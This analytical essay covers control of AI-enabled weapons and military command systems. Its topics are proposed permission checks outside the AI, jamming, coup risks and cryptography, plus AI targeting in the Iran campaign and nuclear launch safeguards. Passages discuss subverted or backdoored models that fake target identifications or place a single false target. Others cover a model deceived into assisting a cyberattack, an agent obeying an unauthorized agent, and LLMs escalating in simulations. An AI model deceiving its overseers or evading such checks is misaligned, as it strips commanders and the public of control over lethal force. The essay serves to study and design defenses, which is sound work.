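| Records | Senate text only: target-selection data and logic | A map of every component that touches a critical signal |

The comparison with nuclear weapons rules is a little unfair to the directive. The four nuclear safety standards are just as broad, calling for "positive measures" and leaving the detail to lower-level manuals. Autonomous weapons have lower-level documents too, including Manual 5000.101. Nuclear programs can also apply for deviations. The Air Force can have outsiders read critical nuclear software line by line because there is so little of it. Nobody could do that for every update to every drone, and reading a neural network's weights would reveal little anyway.

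Cost doesn't fully explain the vagueness. Without inspecting the model's weights, the Pentagon could specify which component must enforce a weapon's limits and require that component to work even when the targeting software has gone wrong. The 2023 directive doesn't do this, and neither do the Senate committee's provisions as the Arms Control Association describes them.

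## Proposals for a permission check outside the AI

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, has proposed filling this gap in Directive 3000.09 with a separate mechanism between the AI and the weapon's ability to act, which would enforce the weapon's limits. He described it in two opinion articles published by the Modern War Institute at West Point in June and August 2026. His permission check is probably the closest published counterpart to a permissive action link (PAL) for autonomous weapons. A PAL requires only a single code, but this check would have to continually determine what the weapon may do throughout a mission.

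Oktenli complains that current policy "describes a requirement without supplying a mechanism." A fast weapon can finish an action before anyone has time to review it, so its commander is responsible for a decision he didn't make. Steps that look harmless individually can add up to serious harm. An enemy can also persuade an AI to abandon its restraint. Oktenli cites a cyberattack on about thirty organizations, disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. The model did most of the work, and people intervened at only a few points.

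### Three properties of the check

The first property is that something outside the model enforces permission at the point where the weapon acts. An enemy who controls what the AI sees may cause it to treat an attack as authorized, but the same trick should not work on a separate mechanism. Oktenli would keep the model's built-in restraints as a first layer and strengthen the outside check by anchoring it in hardware the AI doesn't control. Like a PAL, the check has to be on a mandatory path, or the AI could act without it.

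A permission check outside the AI treats the AI as a black box, which suits a military that buys models it cannot inspect. Reviewers might still be able to read the check itself if its designers keep it small.

The second property is a pause before any high-stakes action. If valid authority does not arrive within a set time, the weapon aborts. Many supervised weapons instead attack unless the operator objects. Oktenli wants a weapon that stops when it lacks authority "rather than continuing because no one said no." This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of denying by default to strikes.

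The third property is that graver actions need stricter authority. An AI might collect sensor data or change position by itself, because those acts are reversible and low-stakes. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, would need a person's explicit approval to attack near a protected civilian site. The system would also hand the decision to a person whenever its inputs became less trustworthy or its proposed action did not match its own assessment. The operator would see only four possible outcomes: act, hand over to a human, hold or abort.

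Oktenli writes that each property answers one of his three complaints, but the complaint about individually harmless steps that add up to harm is only partly answered. If the steps end in a strike, the check can block the strike. But a reconnaissance drone that passes targets to artillery never fires anything itself, and each of its reports might count as a low-stakes act.

### A loitering munition that loses its link

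Oktenli's August article for the Modern War Institute deals with a narrower problem, which is how a weapon that has lost a permission should get it back. He uses "permission state" to mean the set of actions that a weapon's software may carry out without fresh human input. Legal authority stays with commanders and operators. His example runs as follows:

1. A loitering munition is flying within limits that its commander approved in advance.
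2. Its radio link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke, decoys or electronic attack degrade what its sensors show.
3. Its permissions shrink at once, and it stops short of its widest attack mode.
4. One thing then improves. A clean position update arrives, the target's track steadies for a few seconds, or the link flickers back.
5. The munition does not regain its full permissions yet. It needs good evidence that lasts, independent corroboration, fresh input from an operator, or some combination of these.

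The danger comes between the last two steps, where software that treated recovery as the reverse of failure would restore full permission as soon as one reading crossed its threshold. Oktenli's rule is that permission should "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately."

Engineers use a similar rule in thermostats. A heater that switched on just below 20 degrees and off just above it would switch constantly, so they leave a gap between the two temperatures. When a weapon's permission to fire switches on and off in this way, Oktenli calls it "permission flapping." This is dangerous because an enemy could use intermittent interference to influence when the weapon may fire.

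Requiring good readings to last protects against a jammed sensor that produces a clean-looking reading by chance. If this happens at random 1 time in 10, a weapon that accepts a single clean reading has about a 96 percent chance of recovering its permission too early over 30 readings. The chance of ten clean readings in a row within those 30 is about 2 in a billion. But as with the unique signal in nuclear weapons, these odds apply only to random errors. An enemy who can supply convincing false data for long enough will satisfy any requirement that good readings last, which is a reason to require corroboration or an operator as well.

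Oktenli does not propose one recovery rule for every weapon. He wants each program to go through the same process:

- Before fielding, developers define what must be true for each class of action, from navigating to nominating a target to attacking it.
- They write separate rules for losing a permission and regaining it.
- They tie a restored permission to the evidence that earned it, so that it lapses if the sensor image, target track, navigation data, model version or policy changes before the weapon acts.
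- A red team attacks the recovery step, and testers plot what the weapon is permitted to do throughout the attack.

The Pentagon's testing manual calls for tests with hostile inputs and degraded conditions, but Oktenli points out that it does not make permission over time a standard measurement. Adding that measurement may be his easiest suggestion to adopt. By his definition, every autonomous weapon already has a permission state, so testers could start recording it before a new check is built.

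### Proposals with partial precedents

Oktenli's scheme is still a proposal. Neither article describes a prototype, reports a field trial, or estimates how often the check would refuse a valid attack or allow a bad one. Oktenli has since discussed authorization for the Army's linked software in *The Army Is Connecting Its Apps. Who Authorizes Their Actions?* (2026).

Engineers have built and tested parts of the idea. The component that screened commands on DARPA's quadcopter and the geofence on the Little Bird helicopter are evidence that a check outside the main software can enforce a simple rule even when part of that software is hostile. Neither had to determine whether a strike was serious enough to require human approval, or when to restore a weapon's permissions after jamming.

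Oktenli expects commanders to welcome the check because they will be more willing to send an autonomous weapon to the front if they can limit what it does there. The Army's eventual acceptance of PALs in Europe partly supports this prediction.

### Jamming as a way to disarm the weapon

Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows jamming shrinks a weapon's permissions can jam continuously to create a safe area for himself. He replies that the enemy is attacking sensors, navigation and radio links anyway, and that a weapon that keeps full permission in those conditions "simply converts uncertainty into permission" without overcoming the jamming.

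He proposes deciding before the mission what the weapon may still do when conditions deteriorate. It might lose permission to attack but still be allowed to navigate, watch, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. Or it could remain free to attack some kinds of target as long as several independent onboard sensors agreed, but need fresh confirmation from outside for others.

This reply does more to prevent unauthorized attacks than to ensure that authorized ones happen. A munition that is permitted only to watch a column of tanks will not stop it. Britain decided against code locks on its submarines because the message might not get through when it was needed, and an army under heavy jamming faces a similar risk. The size of this drawback depends largely on how many kinds of target the munition may attack on the evidence of its onboard sensors alone. Allowing more kinds would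 make jamming less effective but would leave more to the AI's reading of its own sensors.

Oktenli leaves that choice to the people responsible for each weapon, since a short-range defense against a mass attack needs different rules from a munition flying near civilians. This flexibility is sensible, but it allows a service that dislikes the check to write rules so loose that the check rarely stops anything. The Strategic Air Command similarly undermined its Minuteman locks by keeping the code in the launch centers.

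### Approval without judgment

A person with only seconds to approve a strike may agree without properly reviewing it. Oktenli warns in his June article for the Modern War Institute that when a machine is reviewed at human speed, supervision "becomes a formality the enemy can plan around." His pause deals with a reviewer who is too slow, because the weapon aborts, but it does not stop a reviewer from approving a strike too quickly.

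Grading actions by their stakes helps more, because it reduces the number of requests. Oktenli imagines an AI making hundreds of small decisions a minute. At 300 a minute, a person reviewing every decision would have a fifth of a second for each, but would have 20 seconds if the system referred only 1 in 100. That could be enough time to notice that a supposed missile launcher is a bus, if the picture is clear and the reviewer has no other tasks.

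Even with fewer requests, reviewers may not check each one carefully. A reviewer who has seen the AI get 99 targets right may assume that the hundredth is right too, much as the Patriot crews of 2003 had come to trust their software. The length of the pause is also a compromise, because a short one will rush reviewers and let some valid attacks expire, while a long one may give the target time to drive away. Oktenli does not suggest a figure, and finding a good one would take trials with real crews. Until then, an approval within the window is good evidence that a person agreed to the strike, but much weaker evidence that he assessed it himself.

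### Facts that come from the AI

Placing the check outside the AI protects the rule, but the check also needs facts to apply the rule. A rule might permit attacks on missile launchers within one valley for half an hour. A simple device can measure the time and compare the weapon's position with a map, but it cannot distinguish a launcher from a bus. If it relies on the AI to identify the target, a tampered or misaligned model can obtain permission for a strike that the rule forbids. The third property has the same weakness if the AI estimates how serious an action is.

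Oktenli proposes independent corroboration. His suggested conditions include healthy sensors, sound navigation, geofences, limits around protected sites and agreement between different kinds of sensor. Agreement helps only if the sources are independent. If one neural network interprets images from both an ordinary camera and a heat camera, a backdoor in that network could affect both results. Oktenli also suggests that the system defer to a human when a proposed action doesn't match "its own assessment." This could catch an accidental malfunction, but it would offer little protection against a subverted model, which could make the two match.

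The check is therefore much better at limiting where and when a weapon attacks than at confirming what it attacks. Those limits would still be worth having, because a subverted munition that can't leave one valley and can attack for only half an hour could do far less harm than one free to fly to a city.

### Whoever holds the keys

A permission check that reliably accepts the right credentials gives great power to whoever holds them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed soldiers, who can refuse to take part. A few soldiers are sometimes enough if the rest of the army stands aside. About 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. If AI weapons replaced soldiers, a coup leader might not have to persuade anyone.

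Three of the routes Davidson and colleagues describe involve weapons the military already has. The weapons might be built to obey one leader, be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, or be hacked. An outside check could help against secret loyalty and hacking, as long as the plotters could not produce a valid authorization. It would not help against a leader entitled to give the orders, because each of his orders would pass the check. Oktenli's articles are about enforcing the commander's authority and do not discuss who would restrain the commander.

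Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. One way is to keep the existing hierarchy, with junior officers each controlling a small group of weapons, so that a general has to work through human subordinates. Another is to let large groups of weapons act together only when several people approve the order. Bigger changes in objectives could require approval from more people, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

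Dividing the keys need not make valid orders less reliable. Suppose each official has a 1 in 100 chance of being willing to misuse the weapons and a 1 in 10 chance of being out of reach, and that all these chances are independent.

| Who must approve | Chance that enough officials would misuse the weapons | Chance that a valid order fails because too few are in reach |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
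| Any three of five | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 120 |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | about 4 in 10 |

Requiring approval from any three of five officials is better in both respects than relying on one. The advantage shrinks if the five are not independent, for example if one president appointed them all or they all rely on the same false report. Group approval is also slow. It could work for opening a campaign, but is unlikely to work for each shot in an air-defense battle.

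The paper recommends two further safeguards against secretly loyal weapons. One is a hard-coded remote off-switch under human control, which does not depend on a neural network behaving well. The other is buying from several suppliers, so that no single one could subvert enough weapons for a coup. Davidson and colleagues note that this fails if the suppliers all use AI from the same company.

Their scenarios assume AI much more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and they admit to "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work best. They also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but reply that some would be hard for one person to remove, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they already had the means. But the case for dividing keys doesn't depend on their forecasts. Saltzer and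 Schroeder recommended separate keys in 1975, and American nuclear forces have long applied the same idea even to trusted personnel.

### Authentication and the December 2026 findings

A permission check won't protect a weapon if an enemy can forge an approval, no matter how many keys the check requires. It has to establish who sent an authorization, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether it applies to the action the weapon is about to take. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents, which had no way to check these things, accepted a "GO" from another agent that had no authority to give it.

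Oktenli does not specify a method. Computers commonly use digital signatures, a form of the public-key cryptography that reportedly helps to manage PAL codes. The commander's equipment would hold the private key that signs orders, and an enemy who took apart a captured drone would find only the public key that checks them. This protection depends on calculating the private key from the public one being too hard for anyone to do. Anyone who found an easy way could sign orders as the commander, and the pause would not stop them, because a forged approval that passes the check counts as authority.

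In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security now relies on. These weaknesses are mathematical, so careful programming alone would not remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods chosen to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

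The consequences for weapons are unclear. The statement does not mention weapons or specify whether the weaknesses would let someone forge signatures, read secret messages or do both. The blog post *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had received a briefing but could not give all the details. He advised people to make a cautious assumption about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography," the two main older families of public-key methods, both of which can produce signatures.

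The US government's advice bears more directly on a check anchored in hardware. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. By law, these systems include computers that are an integral part of a weapon. The agency singled out firmware signatures, which a device uses to recognize genuine updates to its built-in software, and hardware roots of trust, the components on which its other security checks rely. It warned that both may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so some owners may have to replace the hardware.

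This complicates Oktenli's first property. Building the check into hardware makes it harder for the AI to tamper with, but can also make it harder for the owners to repair. A drone bought with a weak signature method might keep it for its whole service life. The NSA advises buyers to write the newer algorithms into their contracts and to leave enough memory and processing power for future changes. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that national security systems face a January 1 deadline under the agency's newer rules, and argues that the ability to switch algorithms is a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

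An earlier result supports Otto's argument. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model had helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in use, and HAWK is not one of the government's standards, but it shows that even a new method can have an undiscovered weakness. A permission check meant to last for decades therefore needs a secure way to change its cryptography. Whoever controls that process can decide which signatures the check accepts, and so has as much power over the weapon as the people who hold the keys.

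## AI in command systems and in nuclear launch decisions

A permission check with sound cryptography can confirm only that an order came from the right commander, not that he had good reason to give it. No lock on the weapon removes this weakness, because a commander misled by his software still gives a genuine order.

AI can have three roles in a command system. It can make the decision to attack, so that an attack follows from its output without a further human choice. It can carry orders by routing or checking messages between commanders and weapons. It can also inform human decisions by supplying warnings, maps and target lists. Locks on weapons guard against software starting an attack by itself, and digital signatures keep software that carries orders from changing them unnoticed, but neither safeguard detects a mistake in a target list.

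Most rules focus on AI that makes decisions. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI controlling it. In practice, however, software that only supports a commander has a great deal of control over what he does if he rarely has the time or the means to question it.

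### Maven in the Iran campaign

The largest public example of AI in the informing role is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon and which American forces used in the air campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets in drone and satellite video, and a person reviews the labels. The system then ranks the forces that could attack by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen, so Maven transmits orders as well as informing the people who give them.

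Since late 2024 the system has also included Anthropic's Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask for lists of a given type of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by importance. After a strike, the software can read the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

Before Maven, staff consulted eight or nine separate systems and moved information between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said that people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Combining everything on one screen made this work much faster. It may also have removed an accidental safeguard, because an analyst comparing printouts from different terminals has some chance of noticing that they disagree.

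The campaign's figures are easy to misread. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the military used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in that time. The total reached 13,000 over 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the first day's count was about three times the average. A likely reason is that the campaign began with an existing target list, and adding new targets took time because someone had to identify and validate each one (CSIS, *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*).

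The public figures are therefore not enough to work out how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Officers may have examined many of the first 1,000 targets weeks before the war, and the number of reviewers is not public. The often-repeated figure of about 20 people comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, not from the review of targets in Iran. In those exercises, an Army corps using Maven needed only about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

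The military insists that people remained in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, though RTÉ also quotes him as saying that AI can turn hours or days of work "into seconds." Congress has had trouble checking such assurances. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Representative Rob Wittman, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, was confident that a human was in the loop, but according to its headline, the committee's leaders didn't know how the military was using AI in the war.

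Outside review is also harder than it was for nuclear weapon software, because Maven's users can change what it does. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that military AI tools include kits that let people who can't program build their own applications, and even partly autonomous agents for routine tasks. Classified use of Maven rose 89 percent in a month during the war. No independent team could have read the code for all of these applications and agents before someone relied on them.

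### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. According to a preliminary military assessment that Klare describes, American intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school, and the building ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. *Top US Intelligence Officials Are Facing Tough Questions About the Iran War* (2026) says the outdated data reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

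It is unclear whether AI contributed. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime." They may well be right, and there is no evidence of hacking or misalignment. But the strike shows that a weapon's own safeguards can do little about bad information. The missile evidently went where its operators sent it, so a code lock or a geofence around the intended target would not have stopped it.

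A subverted program could exploit the same weakness deliberately. Suppose 1 percent of 13,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch nine errors in ten will miss 13 wrong targets, and reviewers who catch half will miss 65. If the reviewers check against the same outdated map that produced the errors, they may miss all 130. Random errors are spread across the list, but a subverted program could place a single false target where it would do the most damage and keep the rest of the list accurate.

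### How readily people defer to machines

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. In an early experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges. Some students had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to point out a problem, these students responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the computer. When the computer gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, although they knew that the gauges were reliable.

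Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a quick series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's opinions were random, and the researchers had told participants that it could be wrong. Participants still reversed their decisions in most cases when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent before the advice to about 50 percent after it, the same as guessing.

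The participants in these studies were not officers, and no lives depended on their choices. Trained staff with more time might do better, and knowledge of AI seems to matter. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a test of 9,000 people in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it somewhat, those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. A short training course could therefore make officers more likely to trust AI too much if it teaches them just enough to feel comfortable with it.

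Field evidence is thinner and comes mostly from journalists. Just Security cites reports that Israeli operators often treated recommendations from Lavender, a targeting system, as if they were human decisions. Kane and Chaudhry think language models may encourage deference because they write articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. They also warn that operators may instead learn to distrust a badly tested model and work around it.

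Witnesses told Congress at a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was almost certainly the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), whose five witnesses included experts from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Authenticating a target is much slower than authenticating an order. A computer can check an order's signature in milliseconds, but confirming that a building is still a barracks may take a new photograph or a call to someone who knows the town. The witnesses' warning is plausible given the experiments, though nobody has published how often reviewers in the Iran campaign rejected a target.

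### Commitments on nuclear launch

Governments have been firmest about who makes the decision when it involves nuclear weapons, where the stakes are highest. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of American nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in nuclear decisions. The White House's account of President Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping of China in Lima on November 16, 2024, included one sentence on the subject. Congress added a statement of policy to the fiscal 2025 defense act a month later, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put a ban in its draft of the fiscal 2027 bill.

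| Text | Key wording | Roles it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Nuclear Posture Review*, 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use | Deciding, carrying orders and informing |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Deciding |
| Fiscal 2025 defense act | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, or the validation of orders | Deciding and carrying orders |
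| Senate committee's draft, fiscal 2027 | No AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Deciding |

The 2022 wording is the broadest because it includes "informing." It is also the easiest to undo, since any administration can replace its predecessor's policy. It does not specify what the human in the loop must be able to check, so an officer who watches an AI's warning display and passes on what it shows would arguably satisfy it.

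The Senate committee's ban would be harder to reverse if it became law, but it is narrower. It would stop a machine from launching a missile, but it would not prevent an AI from wrongly telling the president that Russian missiles were on the way. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee left out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on June 2. That omission matters less for the risk of an unauthorized launch than for the harm an authorized one would do. A president choosing among strike options in a few minutes has no practical way to check how they were prepared, so an AI that helped prepare them could affect how many people would die.

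### Perimeter and the dispute over Dead Hand

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer than any other country to letting machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In 1985 it put into service Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, to ensure that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders.

Sources still disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on the Soviet officer Valery Yarynich, describes a system that left the final launch decision to people. The leadership would have to activate it during a crisis. If it then lost contact with the leadership, and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. These would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In this account, Soviet designers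 considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it. However, General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told the American researcher John Hines in 1992 that, once switched on in a crisis, the system could launch everything automatically when triggered by light, radiation and pressure.

Hoffman's account is more detailed, and most specialists accept it, but the officers may still have had little freedom to refuse. They would be sealed underground, unable to reach anyone senior. The system's sensors would be their main evidence of what had happened above, so they would have little way to tell if the sensors were wrong. Leaving the decision to them is legally quite different from an automatic launch, but it adds much less protection than that difference suggests.

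Perimeter's defenders argue that it made war less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait when a warning is doubtful, because he doesn't have to launch before his own missiles are destroyed. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated, AI-based response system for the United States, arguing that new missiles leave too little time for people to decide. The proposal found little official support. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center and was a strong advocate of military AI, called nuclear command and control the "one area where I pause."

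### Fifty missiles that went silent

Perimeter treats lost communications as one sign that an attack may have succeeded, but communications can also fail for ordinary reasons. On October 23, 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the US land-based force, for most of an hour.

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in the New York Times in 2017 that the crews could not have fired the missiles or known whether someone else was trying to. Officials considered whether the system had been hacked, and concern reached the White House. The Air Force soon traced the problem to an improperly installed circuit card in an underground computer. It also maintained that it could have controlled the missiles by backup means. No evidence of an attack has emerged since.

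Perimeter monitors contact with the country's leaders, whereas the crews in Wyoming had lost contact with their missiles. Perimeter also requires evidence of nuclear explosions, so a loose circuit card would not have met its conditions. But both cases depend on a person or machine interpreting silence. The American arrangement was safer in this respect because the silence triggered nothing automatically, which gave crews and engineers time to find out what was wrong.

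### AI in warning and communications

STRATCOM wants to use AI to inform decisions and carry messages. General Anthony Cotton, who then led the command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decisions but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." The case for this use is strong in some respects. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. If software can sort sensor data a few minutes faster, the president has that much more time to think. AI could also route messages around damaged links, notice signs of hacking, and identify a failing circuit card before it disrupts a squadron.

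People and conventional software have also made serious mistakes in missile warning. On November 9, 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. A good AI monitor might have recognized the exercise at once.

The first argument against using AI to warn of missile attacks is the shortage of data. No country has suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train and test a warning model on simulations. Nobody would know how well it would perform in a real attack, and it might make errors unlike anything in the simulations. In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused Soviet satellites to report five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He used general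 knowledge that was not in the satellite data. A modern AI might reason the same way, but nobody could be sure beforehand that it would.

AI advice about how to respond raises further doubts. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five language models play the leaders of rival countries in a simulation. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment is a reason to test AI advisers carefully, but it doesn't show how current ones would behave, because the models are now old and were playing leaders, not advising them.

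The rarity of real attacks is a deeper problem, and better models only partly solve it. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on a given day, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Even with a system this accurate, an alarm would have only about a 9 percent chance of being real, because false alarms would be about ten times as common as attacks.

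A second source changes the result dramatically if it is independent:

| What raised the alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One system | about 9 percent |
| Two independent systems | about 99.9 percent |
| Two systems that share an AI, which causes half of each one's false alarms | about 16 percent |

The United States already relies on this principle. Its commanders look for confirmation from both satellites that detect the heat of a launch and ground radars that detect the missile itself, which are unlikely to fail in the same way. In 1979, officers checked with the sensor sites directly, found no missiles and called off the alert. Passing the data from both kinds of sensor through one AI model before people see it would lose most of the benefit, as the last row of the table shows.

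### Protecting people who rely on AI advice

The best-supported protection is a separate channel of information that doesn't pass through the AI. Decades of nuclear warning practice support this approach. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a House bill introduced on July 17 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The bill would also make appropriate human judgment a clear legal requirement, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

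The Minab case shows why requiring the second source to be non-AI is not enough. An outdated map is a non-AI source, and checking the target against it would have confirmed the mistake. The second source also needs to be recent and different from whatever the AI used. A fresh image would qualify if an analyst examined it without seeing the AI's label. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this rule in targeting, so how much time it would add is unknown.

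Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, favors having people and machines check each other for mistakes. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that "humans alone make mistakes" and that machines alone do too. The approach is reasonable for accidental errors and could be more accurate than either people or machines alone. But it works only if people disagree with the machine when they should, which participants in the experiments often failed to do.

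Changing how software presents its advice may help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them answer first or wait for the advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Answering first is not enough, because Holbrook's participants did so and then changed their minds. A command could instead record the officer's first answer and send every disagreement with the software to another officer, who would have to settle it without knowing which answer came from the machine, though this extension of the research is untested. Participants in the 2021 study also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so officers might press to have them switched off.

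Slowing down is the simplest remedy, but it has the greatest drawback for a military that values speed. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on AI-based targeting decisions until, among other conditions, the speed and scale of operations stay "within the cognitive capacities of users." The experiments suggest that some limit is sensible, but they don't show how many targets per hour it should allow. Commanders could find that number by planting known errors in exercises and measuring how many of them reviewers catch at different speeds.

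Existing rules could also more clearly cover AI that informs decisions. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change." The extension would bring tools such as Maven under the directive's testing requirements, though a hidden flaw would be as hard to find through testing in a planning tool as in a weapon.

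A more basic option for nuclear weapons is to make launch decisions depend less on warning. Blair and other critics long urged the United States to give up plans to launch its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads arrive. A president could then wait for physical evidence of an attack instead of having to choose within minutes, and a false warning, from an AI or any other source, would do much less harm. A real attack might destroy many of those missiles in their silos, but supporters reply that submarines would survive to retaliate. Britain's policy of last resort already relies on this reasoning.

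## Sharing control technology with rival states and proving that it works

A country with perfect control over its own missiles can still be hit by a missile that a rival's leaders never ordered launched, so it has a selfish reason to want the rival's weapons secured against unauthorized use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the nuclear precedent and suggests that Washington may again want to make its competitors safer out of self-interest. That precedent is discouraging, because although the question of sharing PALs, the code locks on American nuclear weapons, came up with the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan, there is no public evidence that any of them received the locks.

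### Soviet reliance on people

According to Bellovin, the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people." They divided control of their weapons among the military, the KGB and a political officer, so an officer who wanted to use a weapon without orders would have needed help from outside his chain of command.

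Like the American two-person rule, this works only while the people checking each other are independent. In August 1991 the Soviet defense minister and the head of the KGB, whose organizations were among those supposed to check each other, both joined the attempt to overthrow President Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within days and nobody used a nuclear weapon. A code lock would not necessarily have stopped the plotters from using one, because a defense minister is one of the people most likely to have access to the codes.

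The Soviets may have turned down the American PALs because they already had their own. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), reports a belief that the Soviets had PALs by the late 1960s. Bellovin gives no source for the 1971 offer.

### China's request and help for Pakistan

China asked for the technology in the 1990s, after its nuclear scientists had worked with American ones for years. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear power and civil nuclear safety that was eager to learn. Washington apparently did not grant the request. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories broke off at the end of the decade, after allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

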